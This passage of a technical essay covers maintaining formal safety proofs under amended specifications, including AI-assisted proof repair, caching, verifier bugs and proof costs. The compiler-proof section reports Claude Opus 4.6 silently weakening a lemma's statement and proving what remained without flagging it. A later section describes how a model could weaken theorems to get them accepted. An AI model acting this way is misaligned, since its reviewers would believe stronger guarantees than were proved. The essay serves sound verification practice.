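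The experiment also compares repair with generation, which few experiments do. Six of the twelve proofs had failed during development, and the other six were working proofs that the researchers had deleted. Each of the three workflows with repeated attempts succeeded in all 18 runs on the deleted proofs, but in only 11 to 14 of 18 runs on the historical failures. The historical theorems may have been harder, but success rates for regenerating deleted proofs could still overstate how well models repair proofs that break during development.

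### Theory drift

Forbidden edits can also build up slowly in a project that has no contract. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) describes "theory drift", in which a series of individually accepted edits changes what a project proves without anyone deciding to change it.

The example is a controller that pumps water into the upper of two connected tanks to keep the lower one at a target level. It has four requirements: neither tank overflows, the level settles within a set time, it then stays near the target, and the system performs acceptably for enough of the time. The project began with nine files of definitions and theorem statements, with ten proofs missing. Developers used ChatGPT to look for the proofs, and the project grew to 16 files. Isabelle accepted all 16, with no proof skipped and no axiom added.

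An audit then compared the result with the 100 original declarations and found material changes in 16. The most serious one affected the main theorem:

Original: valid parameters ∧ run of the controller ⇒ safe ∧ settles ∧ tracks ∧ available

Drifted: valid parameters ∧ settles ∧ tracks ∧ available ⇒ safe ∧ settles ∧ tracks ∧ available

The drifted theorem assumes three of the four requirements it concludes. Its proof is valid but establishes only that the tanks don't overflow. The project still exported the result as "end-to-end assurance". Another edit changed "below capacity" to "at or below capacity", so a full tank now counted as safe.

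Some changes were necessary, because some original definitions were placeholders that somebody had to fill in and some theorems needed extra conditions to be true. But nobody had separated these changes from the ones that weakened the requirements.

To recover, Woodcock and colleagues went back to the nine original files and proved the ten missing results under CAPRI contracts, reusing mathematics from the larger version. Whenever a task required changing a statement or definition, the developer first had to approve a wider contract. The last of these wider contracts allowed edits to four named files and protected the rest.

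The new main theorem no longer assumes the requirements separately. It applies to every run that fits a formal description, but that description contains clauses about safety and tracking, and nobody has yet proved that the controller's runs fit it. Much of the original proof work therefore remains, as a separate, named obligation.

### What reviewers have to read

Reading theorem statements takes far less time than reading proofs. If Rocq or Isabelle has accepted a proof without skipped steps or extra axioms, the statement and the definitions it depends on determine exactly what has been proved, so in principle reviewers can ignore the proof itself.

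In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write about 7,800 lines of proof for one stage of a compiler. This was proof generation, with a human proof of a similar stage as the template. One lemma was meant to help show that a program that runs forever still does so after compilation. The template's method requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the original, but this stage can reduce the number of steps, as with one function call that takes three steps before compilation and two after. The model removed the step count from the lemma's statement and proved what was left, without reporting the problem.

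Paraskevopoulou discovered the change when the proof of the top-level theorem needed the missing part. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate. People often discover a weakened lemma this way, because another proof that relies on it fails. No later proof depends on the top-level theorem, so people have to check that one themselves. Paraskevopoulou recommends reviewing proof bodies as well as statements. Reading the proofs can reveal a problem earlier, but people still need to read the final theorem and its definitions carefully.

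The second report is closer to an amendment, because a new feature made an old invariant false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a verified garbage collector, a program that finds memory no longer in use. The collector groups objects by age and can examine young ones without searching all the old ones. Its original proof assumed that no old object points to a younger one, which was true as long as programs couldn't modify existing objects. The new version lets programs modify them, so the collector has to record every pointer from an old object to a younger one. Otherwise, it might discard a young object that is still in use.

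OpenAI's agent Codex proposed the new invariant, that every such pointer is in the record, and Wang confirmed that it was right for this collector. Codex could add lemmas freely, but it had to discuss changes to definitions before making them, and it could strengthen a precondition only with evidence that the program needed it. The work took 59 hours of agent activity and was far from autonomous, since it also took 415 human prompts.

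Rocq accepted the main theorem after a week. Two days later, Wang checked whether the specification of the C code supplied everything the theorem assumed, and found that it still contained the old "no such pointers" condition, which came from the original human proof, not from Codex. If the condition had stayed, the proof about the C code would have covered only memory in which the new feature had created no such pointers. A reviewer who read only the main theorem would have missed this, because the theorem already used the new invariant.

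Reviewing statements alone is therefore enough only if they include the specification of the actual program, every definition the theorem relies on, and the connections between them. That is still much less text than the proofs, but the main theorem about the garbage collector has eight assumptions, most of which refer to further definitions. Engineers can make the review easier by proving a final theorem that joins the program's specification to the main result, so that all remaining assumptions appear in one place. Reviewers must then read those assumptions closely, because changing "below" to "at or below" can alter a single character.

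### Approving the amended statement first

The contract for an ordinary repair doesn't let the model change the theorem's statement. An amendment changes that statement on purpose, so the same contract would block it. Simply removing the restriction would let the model weaken the statement.

The old policy violates Amendment C's new limit of 3, so it cannot be proved to comply. Suppose an operator asks a model to update the proof files for the new limit and lets it edit everything. The model could get Isabelle to accept the files by changing the 3 back to 2, by redefining "position", or by adding the assumption that the robot never moves left. The repair should fail instead, so that the engineers learn they have to change the policy.

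People therefore need to settle the new statement before the model starts work:

1. Engineers write the amended statement and any new definitions, leaving the proof empty.
2. They compare it with the old version in both directions, to see what the amendment adds and what it gives up. They also check that at least one realistic behaviour satisfies the assumptions.
3. Once the people responsible have approved the text, it becomes the protected baseline, together with all the definitions it uses.
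4. The model may edit only the proofs. If it needs to change anything else, it stops and somebody decides whether to approve a wider contract.

In the fourth step, the original obligation should stay on record even if the new contract allows a weaker theorem. Otherwise, a requirement that was too difficult to prove could disappear without anyone deciding to withdraw it.

This procedure prevents unapproved changes, but a long series of approved ones can still cause drift, because each contract compares the new files only with the most recent baseline and each small concession may look reasonable on its own. The double-tank audit found the larger change because it went back to the first version. After several amendments, operators should compare the current theorem with the original requirements as well as with the last approved text.

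## How cached and incremental results can be wrong

Suppose the robot's specification reads "keep p above LIMIT", and a separate file sets LIMIT to 2. A verifier proves that the robot complies, and the operator's software caches the verdict with the specification's text as the key. Amendment C then changes LIMIT to 3. The specification's text hasn't changed, so the software finds the old verdict and reports a pass, although the robot can come to rest at 2.5.

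A stored verdict holds only for the inputs that produced it, and the text of the specification is just one of them:

| Input | Example of a change the cache has to notice |
|---|---|
| Specification text | "p > 2" becomes "p > 3" |
| Definitions beneath the text | LIMIT changes from 2 to 3 in another file |
| Policy | Retraining changes the weights but not the file name |
| World model | Full braking yields 0.5 instead of 1 |
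| Tool version | An update fixes a bug that produced false proofs |
| Tool settings | The tolerance for counting an output as a violation changes |

A cache can return a false pass if it doesn't track an input that affects the result. Tracking an irrelevant input only causes unnecessary runs, so an operator who isn't sure whether an input matters should have the cache track it.

### Four conditions for sound reuse

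Discarding every result after every change would be safe but would save nothing, so a tool has to work out which results a change affects. Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, use a dependency graph for this. Their system uses AI agents to design chips and software together, and the graph helps it recheck each revision. Every definition, assumption, statement and proof is a node, linked to the nodes it relies on. According to their theorem, reuse is sound if:

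- the graph has no cycles;
- the recorded links are complete;
- the tool rechecks every affected node against its revised statement and context;
- the tool accepts a theorem only if it has accepted all the premises, apart from the root assumptions, which it takes as given.

Every theorem that the tool keeps or newly accepts then follows from the revised root assumptions. The argument is by induction over the nodes, ordered so that premises come first. Each node follows from its premises, because either the change didn't affect it and its old proof still works, or the tool has just rechecked it. Those premises come earlier in the order, so they already follow from the root assumptions, and therefore the node does too.

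For the robot, the graph might contain four results:

| Result | Relies on |
|---|---|
| Lemma 1: under full braking, the robot travels v²/2 before stopping | Braking limit |
| Lemma 2: s never falls below 2.5 | Policy, starting states, Lemma 1 |
| Lemma 3: if s ≥ 2.5, then p > LIMIT | Value of LIMIT |
| Theorem: p always stays above LIMIT | Lemmas 2 and 3 |

If the link from LIMIT to Lemma 3 is missing, the tool finds nothing to recheck after amendment C and keeps the theorem, producing another stale pass.

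Even with complete links, a tool can keep outdated results if it stops following the links too early. Suppose the floor turns out to be slippery, so full braking yields only 0.5. A tool that rechecks only the results directly linked to the braking limit will reject Lemma 1 but keep Lemma 2 and the theorem.

The tool also has to recheck each node in the right context. SMT solvers can save time by keeping facts loaded from one query to the next. If LIMIT = 2 is still loaded when the tool adds LIMIT = 3, the two facts contradict each other. The solver then can't find a counterexample to anything, so every check passes.

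The condition about premises matters because a proof's last step can be valid even when an earlier one is not. After amendment C, Lemma 3 is false, but Lemmas 2 and 3 still imply the theorem, so a tool that checks only this step will mark the theorem as proved. A tool can also wrongly mark a theorem as proved if it counts a timeout as a success. In one test by Ding and Shang, the checker proved 45 of 59 versions of a program, left 14 unresolved, and never used an unresolved result as a proof.

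Circular dependencies let two false results support each other. Suppose one lemma is that the robot obeys the position rule if it obeys the speed rule, and another is the converse. Both lemmas are true of a robot that breaks both rules, because a conditional statement with a false premise is true. A tool that uses each rule to establish the other would wrongly accept both. The local proofs of Goldberg and colleagues also depend on one another's conclusions, but avoid this problem because each assumes the other requirements only at earlier moments of the run. A dependency graph can treat such a group of proofs as a single node.

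Recording every link by hand is error-prone. For individual solver queries, Ding and Shang instead rebuild the formula after each change and reuse an old result only if the formula, checker, specification and solver context all match. If the rebuilt formula contains LIMIT's value rather than its name, changing the value from 2 to 3 changes the formula, so the old result is not reused.

### Carrying a proof over in the wrong direction

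Ding and Shang also prove that some results remain valid after a change and don't need rechecking. If a proof covers every design that meets a constraint, it also covers every design that meets a stricter one, as long as the requirement and everything else stay the same. It may not cover every design that meets a looser one.

The robot's old proof, for instance, still covers a policy that brakes earlier, but not one that brakes later. The word "tighten" can be confusing here, since tightening the design constraint preserves the proof, while tightening the safety requirement can break it. Stored neural network conflicts also carry over in only one direction.

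One of Ding and Shang's experiments shows what a wrongly loosened constraint can do. A graphics program copies blocks of data into S memory slots and fetches blocks P places ahead of the one in use. If all threads wait for one another after using each block, β is 1, and otherwise it is 0. In the model they checked, the program is safe exactly when

P ≤ S − 2 + β

They replaced this with the looser constraint P ≤ S − 1 and let an optimiser choose the fastest design. With two slots and no waiting, the correct constraint allows only P = 0, but the looser one also allows P = 1. One group of threads can then overwrite data that another group still needs. The optimiser chose this unsafe design for all three problem sizes in the test because the cost model predicted that it would be just as fast and use less memory.

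The verifier rejected the design because it checked the new choice. If a cache had reused the proof for the old constraint, the design would have passed. Unsafe designs may be rare among all possible designs, but an optimiser can still favour them if breaking the safety condition saves time or memory. Training a policy for performance could likewise favour unsafe behaviour that a wrongly loosened safety condition allows.

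### Bugs that outlive their repair

Even when the reuse itself is sound, a cached verdict can be wrong because of a bug in the verifier, and it can stay in the cache after the developers fix the bug. Suppose a faulty verifier "proves" in March that a system meets its specification, and its developers repair it in May. In June an amendment loosens the specification. The operator finds that the old version entails the new one, so they reuse the March result without ever running the repaired verifier on the system.

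Bugs that produce false proofs are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult verification questions. Contest organisers can compare different tools' answers, but a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 neural network verification contest, the tool Marabou reported proving every property in a vision transformer benchmark, and the organisers only later discovered that these results were unsound.

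Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a set of verification questions with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs by a narrow margin while classifying everything nearby correctly. This left 206 counterexamples that strong automated attacks couldn't find. In one network, these inputs were on average 0.00026 away from inputs it classifies correctly. Any tool that reports that no counterexample exists for one of these questions must be wrong.

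Three of the four verifiers tested gave false results. When splitting on neurons, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for all ten questions about two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its average. Both tools use a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the distance between neighbouring windows as always equal to their width. The developers have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 questions about three other networks, and the cause remained unknown.

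The cause of a wrong result determines which stored results an operator has to discard. For the auto_LiRPA bug, the operator only needs to discard verdicts that older versions produced for networks with average pooling. If the cause is unknown, every "proved" verdict from the affected version is suspect.

The annual contest has since adopted this kind of test. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a SoundnessBench category in which every question has a counterexample. Another category encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, half with a counterexample and half without, so it can also expose tools that report violations where none exist. The 2026 contest also included SoundnessBench. Passing these tests doesn't show that a tool has no bugs, especially since the networks are small and artificial.

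### The verified network and the deployed one

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a network slightly different from the one that runs. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers usually run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit floating point, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

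Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can exploit this. They built versions of a digit classifier whose hidden behaviour depends on the numerical precision or the order of additions. Accuracy was 98.11 per cent in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. In one case, processing ten images at a time instead of one on the same graphics processor caused this difference. All eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour that depended on precision.

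These networks were designed to be malicious. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, so a proof with plenty of slack is less likely to be affected. But an amendment can use up that slack. The two-neuron speed controller never exceeds 3, so a tiny rounding error doesn't matter when the limit is 5. If an amendment lowers the limit to 3.0000001, the stored bound still proves compliance in exact arithmetic, but rounding could make the deployed controller exceed the limit.

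The rounding can also change when the policy hasn't. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes, including parallel processing, automatic algorithm selection, and optimisations that merge layers. The standard file format for networks doesn't specify the order of operations. A cache could record the hardware and software versions, but rerunning the same verifier wouldn't help if it doesn't model them.

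Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations in the deployed system, then verifying exactly that computation. Integer arithmetic would also keep results from varying with the order of operations, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it requires different verification methods.

Rounding also affects verification contests. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the exact conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could receive credit for refuting a property that another had correctly proved. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the conditions exactly. If its output misses them by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the property. A stored "violated" verdict should therefore include the tolerance used to accept the counterexample.

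### Proof certificates and verified checkers

Mature neural network verifiers are so large and complex that verifying an entire one would be close to infeasible. A verifier can instead produce a certificate for a smaller program to check. Komendantskaya (2025) says in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that this helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct.

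The proofs that Isac and colleagues added to Marabou meet the first condition. They rule out each case with a weighted sum of inequalities, like the sum showing that the speed controller's two neurons can't both be active. Checking the weights takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a long search.

The first checker for these proofs didn't meet the second condition. It was part of Marabou, written in C++, and used floating-point arithmetic, so it could have had its own bugs and rounding errors. Researchers later wrote a checker in the theorem prover Imandra, which supports exact arithmetic, and proved the checker correct. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Exact arithmetic makes this checker slower. It also still checks a claim about real numbers, so the gap between the verified and the deployed network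 remains.

Another approach is to check the mathematical rules that a verifier uses. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tool called ProveSound, which uses an SMT solver to look for errors in a rule and can establish that the rule is sound for networks of any architecture. For example, one common rule bounds a ReLU neuron from above with a straight line. If the neuron's input x lies between −1 and 3, the line 0.75x + 0.75 is always at least as high as the output. Without the constant, the line gives 2.25 at x = 3, where the true output is 3, so the rule would be unsound. But ProveSound checks rules written in a special language, not the verifier's code, so a correct rule could still have a faulty implementation.

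### Second tools and full runs

A second verifier helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on the average-pooling questions because both used the faulty library. Another tool, PyRAT, made no false claims about these questions but found no counterexamples either, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN would have given "unknown" and "proved", which don't contradict each other. Operators should check which libraries and solvers the tools share, and look into cases where only one tool finds a proof.

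Periodic full runs ignore the cache, so they can catch errors that reuse creates. Ding and Shang compared full checks with graph-based reuse 192 times, on program revisions that included deliberate faults, and the verdicts always agreed. A full run can expose a missing link in the graph, but it won't correct errors from a verifier bug if it uses the same faulty version. It also comes too late if the system is already deployed because of a stale pass, so the operator should do a full run before deploying a system under an important amendment.

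### Checking the final certificate afresh

These reuse errors mostly don't matter if a trusted checker examines the final certificate from scratch. Suppose a stale cache supplies the invariant s ≥ 2.5 after amendment C. The checker rejects it because the safety condition fails, so the error wastes some time but doesn't produce a false pass. Like the clauses that a language model proposes to a model checker, cached results don't have to be reliable if something else checks them.

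But this argument depends on several premises:

- **The certificate covers every case.** If the verifier skips a case because of an old conflict, the certificate still has to prove that case under the new rule. If it merely cites the conflict and the checker accepts the citation, the result can be a false pass.
- **The checker uses current inputs.** It has to build the conditions from the current definitions, policy and world model. If it takes LIMIT = 2 from the cache, it will correctly check the wrong claim.
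- **The checker is sound.** This includes every program it relies on. SymCert, for example, has machine-checked proofs but still trusts an SMT solver.
- **The formal claim is the right one.** A fresh check can't detect that someone has weakened the theorem or that the world model is inaccurate.
- **The deployed system computes what the model describes.** Otherwise, a valid certificate can coexist with unsafe floating-point behaviour.

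If the first three premises hold, errors in the cache can't cause a false pass. The last two premises concern errors that would also affect a proof written from scratch.

A fresh certificate also does not correct cached failures that are out of date. Suppose a cache still contains the result that no controller can satisfy a requirement, although engineers have since fitted the robot with stronger brakes. People might then relax a safety rule that the improved robot could have met. Before they relax it, the operator should test the stored counterexample or counter-strategy against the current system.

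## What large or frequent amendments cost

Trying to reuse an old proof takes time, and if the attempt fails, the operator still has to pay for a fresh proof. Let c be the cost of the attempt, p its chance of success and F the cost of a fresh proof. Trying reuse first costs c + (1 − p)F on average, while starting afresh costs F. Reuse is therefore worth trying if

c < pF

Suppose a fresh proof takes 100 hours. A small amendment changes one limit, and checking the old certificate against it takes an hour and succeeds nine times out of ten. Trying reuse first then takes 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 hours on average. A large amendment rewrites half the clauses. Adapting the old proof takes 30 hours and succeeds one time in five, so trying reuse first takes 30 + 0.8 × 100 = 110 hours on average, and the operator should start afresh. A short attempt may still save time. If the engineers give up after 5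 hours and succeed one time in ten, the average is 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95 hours.

A failed attempt is often useful, although the rule treats it as worthless. Some old invariants may survive and shorten the new proof. For amendment C, the failed check led to a run that breaks the new limit, which saves the engineers from spending 100 hours looking for a proof that doesn't exist.

The rule also leaves out the storage, staff and risk of error that reuse involves. The operator has to keep old certificates, records of what they depend on, tools that can read them, and staff who understand the old proof. If this takes 200 hours a year, reuse saves time overall only from the third small amendment of the year, since each saves 89 hours. The risk of error can matter more. If reuse raises the chance of a false pass by 1 in 10,000, and an accident would do harm equivalent to a million hours of work, the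 expected loss is 100 hours per amendment, more than the 89 saved. Checking the final certificate afresh removes most of this risk.

### What changes have cost the seL4 team

Engineers rarely know c and p in advance. The most detailed record of how much work changes require comes from the seL4 operating-system kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the original proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries. They then describe three additions to the kernel.

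The smallest change was a system call that runs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls as one step. It took a day to design and build and less than a person-week to verify. It was independent of other features, so it required few changes to the old proof.

The largest addition introduced interrupts, page tables and address spaces. It changed about 12 per cent of the kernel prototype's existing code and added another 37 per cent. Building it took several person-months, and re-verification took 1.5 to 2 person-years, or about 32 per cent of the time already spent on verification. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new code required many new invariants, and the team had to prove that every part of the kernel preserves them.

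The third addition was reply capabilities. A capability is a token that entitles a program to use something, and a reply capability entitles the receiver of a message to answer it once. The change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Now it had to create one whenever a message arrived and delete it straight after use. The team had to prove that the old conditions held in many new places. Where they didn't, the team had to write special-case proofs or change invariants, and each changed invariant needed a new proof for the whole kernel.

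Reply capabilities therefore took at least half as much re-verification effort as the largest addition, with far less code. The number of invariants a change touches seems to predict that effort better than the number of lines. Suppose a system has ten operations and ten invariants, with a separate proof that each operation preserves each invariant. Changing one operation reopens ten proofs, while changing one invariant reopens ten plus any others that assumed it. If the proofs for five other invariants all relied on it, that adds 50 more. seL4 has over 150 invariants, most of them interrelated, and establishing them took 80 per cent of the effort in the first of the proof's two main stages.

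Three cases are too few to establish a general law, and Klein and colleagues say they can't quantify the effect of each factor. These were also design changes, which altered both the kernel and the specification that describes its features, so the team had to prove again that the kernel's steps preserve the invariants. An amendment that changes only the specification should usually take less work.

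### Later evidence from seL4

Two security properties that the team added later are closer to an amendment, because they required little change to the kernel's code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that proving one of them, integrity (programs can't modify data without permission), took 7.4 person-months. The team proved it about the short abstract specification, and the existing correctness proof carried it over to the code. They estimate that proving it directly about the code would have taken about ten times as long.

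Proving confidentiality, which means that programs can't learn data without permission, took 40.7 person-months. The abstract specification sometimes allowed several outcomes, such as running either of two programs next. Code that chose between them by looking at a secret would obey the specification and still leak the secret. The team therefore had to spend 18.5 person-months rewriting the specification to allow only one outcome each time and updating the correctness proofs to match. The confidentiality proof itself took 20.4 person-months, and modifying the scheduler took the remaining 1.8. Two requirements that sound equally demanding can therefore take very different amounts of work, depending on whether the old proof has the right form to support them.

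Later design changes followed the same pattern. Small local optimisations took about a day to write and two or three days to verify. A scheduler redesign consisted of small edits, but it broke a few invariants and added a kernel-wide one, and its proof took 9 person-months.

The team's working habits kept the repair work manageable. A server rechecks the proofs after every change and identifies the parts that need repair. New features start on an experimental branch, and the developers discuss them with the verification team before moving them into the verified kernel. Some improvements take a long time to reach the verified kernel. In 2014 it needed 227 processor cycles to pass a message, while the fastest unverified version needed 188.

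Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that predicting how much work a new proof will take is "a bit of a black art", although many cases are easy to predict. The team found the upkeep sustainable, partly because it tried to choose changes that suited the existing design. An operator whose safety rules come from a regulator has less freedom to choose its changes.

New requirements can still break these proofs. At the seL4 Summit (2026), Rob Sison discussed a project to prove that programs can't leak information through timing. The work had broken many existing correctness proofs until the researchers rethought their approach and removed the main cause.

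### How small amendments use up the margin

The robot's policy keeps its stopping point at 2.5 or more, which leaves a margin of 0.5 above the original limit of 2. Suppose the limit now rises in three steps:

| New limit | Margin left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.4 | The old certificate still works |
| 2.3 | 0.2 | The old certificate still works |
| 2.6 | None | The robot can stop at 2.5 and break the rule |

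The first two amendments each take a line of arithmetic. The third requires a new policy and a new proof, although it raises the limit by only 0.1 more than the second did. An amendment's size is therefore a poor guide to the work it requires unless the operator also tracks the remaining margin.

When engineers replace the policy, they decide how much new margin to build in. Suppose they expect the limit to keep rising by 0.2 at a time. With a margin of 0.1, every amendment requires another new policy. With a margin of 1, only every fifth amendment does, but the robot has to stay further from the limit and can't use some space that is safe.

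Amendments can also leave an unnecessary safety margin. Suppose the limit rises to 3.5 during building work, and the engineers move the braking threshold to 3.6. When the limit returns to 2, the check passes at once because the stricter rule entails the looser one. The robot is still safe, but it keeps avoiding floor that it could use again. Lv and colleagues found that repeated local repairs can also make a policy less effective. Operators who often reuse proofs should therefore occasionally rebuild the policy and its certificate from scratch, even when every check passes.

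Errors add up too. If each reuse has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing an unnoticed error, the chance of at least one such error after 100 amendments is about 10 per cent.

### When amendments arrive faster than proofs finish

Suppose a new amendment arrives every seven days and each proof takes ten days. An operator who runs the proofs one after another finishes only 36 a year, while 52 amendments arrive. Extra computers can clear the backlog by working on several proofs at once, but each proof still finishes three days after the next amendment replaces its rule, so the operator never has a proof of the current rule. This problem doesn't arise with cloud access policies because each comparison takes a fraction of a second.

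Donaldson (2026) cites reports from AWS that small, seemingly unrelated edits can stop an automatic verifier from proving code it had proved before. Engineers on the company's verified authorization engine found that this happened more often as the code grew, until it delayed deployments.

**Batching** means collecting several amendments and proving only their combined result. If the pending limits are 2.6, 2.8 and 3, a proof for 3 covers all of them. Batching saves the most time when reuse usually fails. Suppose there are five amendments, each reuse attempt takes an hour, and a fresh proof takes 100 hours whether it covers one amendment or all five. If each attempt has an even chance of success, handling the amendments separately takes 255 hours on average, while a batch takes about 102, because one fresh proof replaces several. If each attempt succeeds nine times out of ten, the averages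 are 55 and 46 hours, and the saving may not justify making the first amendment wait for the fifth. A batch can also fail because of one bad amendment. Engineers can find it by testing half the batch at a time, unless the problem is a conflict between two amendments in different halves.

**Dependency-ordered rechecking** starts with the definitions and statements that other results rely on. If engineers repair the theorem about the robot's position first and then change the definition of its stopping point, they may have to repair the theorem again. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, an AI system for checking mathematics that follows this principle. It proves shared prerequisites once, works on independent tasks in parallel, and makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This approach was 4.2 times faster than working without parallelism.

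One of its proofs has 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependencies among them is 458 levels. Once the statements are fixed, different people or agents can prove them at the same time, even those in the longest chain, because each proof needs only the statements of the results it uses.

**Operating under the stricter of the old and new rules** keeps the system safe while a proof is pending. If an amendment loosens a rule, the operator can keep the old policy and its proof as long as necessary. If it tightens a rule, the old policy may no longer be safe. For amendment C, the operator could add a simple shield that brakes when the robot's stopping point falls to 3.2, then take more time to design a better policy.

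Sometimes neither specification is stricter than the other. Suppose the old one also requires the robot to visit a charger at position 2.5 every hour, while the new one forbids it to go below position 3. No policy can satisfy both, and stopping the robot would satisfy only the new requirement. Before the amendment takes effect, somebody has to decide which requirement to suspend.

### Whether cheap proofs make reuse unnecessary

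In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that formal verification would fail because real programs keep changing, and verifying a modified program might be no easier than verifying the original. Donaldson thinks this objection would be much weaker if AI can keep proofs up to date. A stronger claim is that AI will make new proofs so easy to produce that nobody needs to reuse old ones.

Two large projects in 2026 support this claim. In September, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October, Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). Engineers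 and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens from a model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives that model's price as $50 per million output tokens, which implies a cost of about $300,000, excluding input. For seL4, the 2014 figure of $362 per line of code implies about $3 million, but the two proofs are too different to compare closely.

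Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, about a ninth of the earlier time, and that its tokens cost 20 per cent less. The total cost may have fallen less than the time. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents reproducing the proof, compared with dozens in the first project.

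When AI speeds up fresh proofs, F in the break-even rule falls. For the small amendment, reuse stops being worthwhile when a fresh proof takes less than about 1.1 hours instead of 100. But AI also speeds up proof repair, which reduces c. If F and c both fall tenfold, the decision stays the same.

The Fermat project depended on reuse. The agents failed at first because they lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of all the theorem statements and let them search for results to build on. Agents writing a safety proof from scratch will probably also draw on a library of earlier results, so the practical choice may be how much to reuse.

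Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't settle what to prove. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Lean's mathematical library already contained a version that Anthropic could compare with its own. The classification of finite simple groups took more judgement. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments and consulted experts in the field. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the page for the finished proof by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, adds that one published argument had a problem that required a different approach. FormaTheoria's developers found conflicting definitions in two standard sources, and their system stops and refers doubtful cases to a person.

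An amended safety rule usually has no established version to compare with, so people have to agree on what it should forbid, which assumptions it may make and whether the formal text says the same thing. If reaching agreement takes 120 hours and the proof takes 30, eliminating the proof work would reduce the total by only a fifth. Reuse can also shorten the human work, because reviewers who approved the old definitions can concentrate on the changes.

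Some proofs need large computations even when language models make proofs easier to find. A language model can save a lot of work by finding a short argument, such as the idea of looking at the robot's stopping point, but some proofs about neural networks consist mainly of cases. Checking a billion cases at a millisecond each takes over 11 days on one processor. Donaldson points out that a language model can't shrink a system's state space, although it may help researchers design better algorithms. Unless they find an algorithm that needs far fewer cases, keeping the results that an amendment doesn't affect can still save days of computation.
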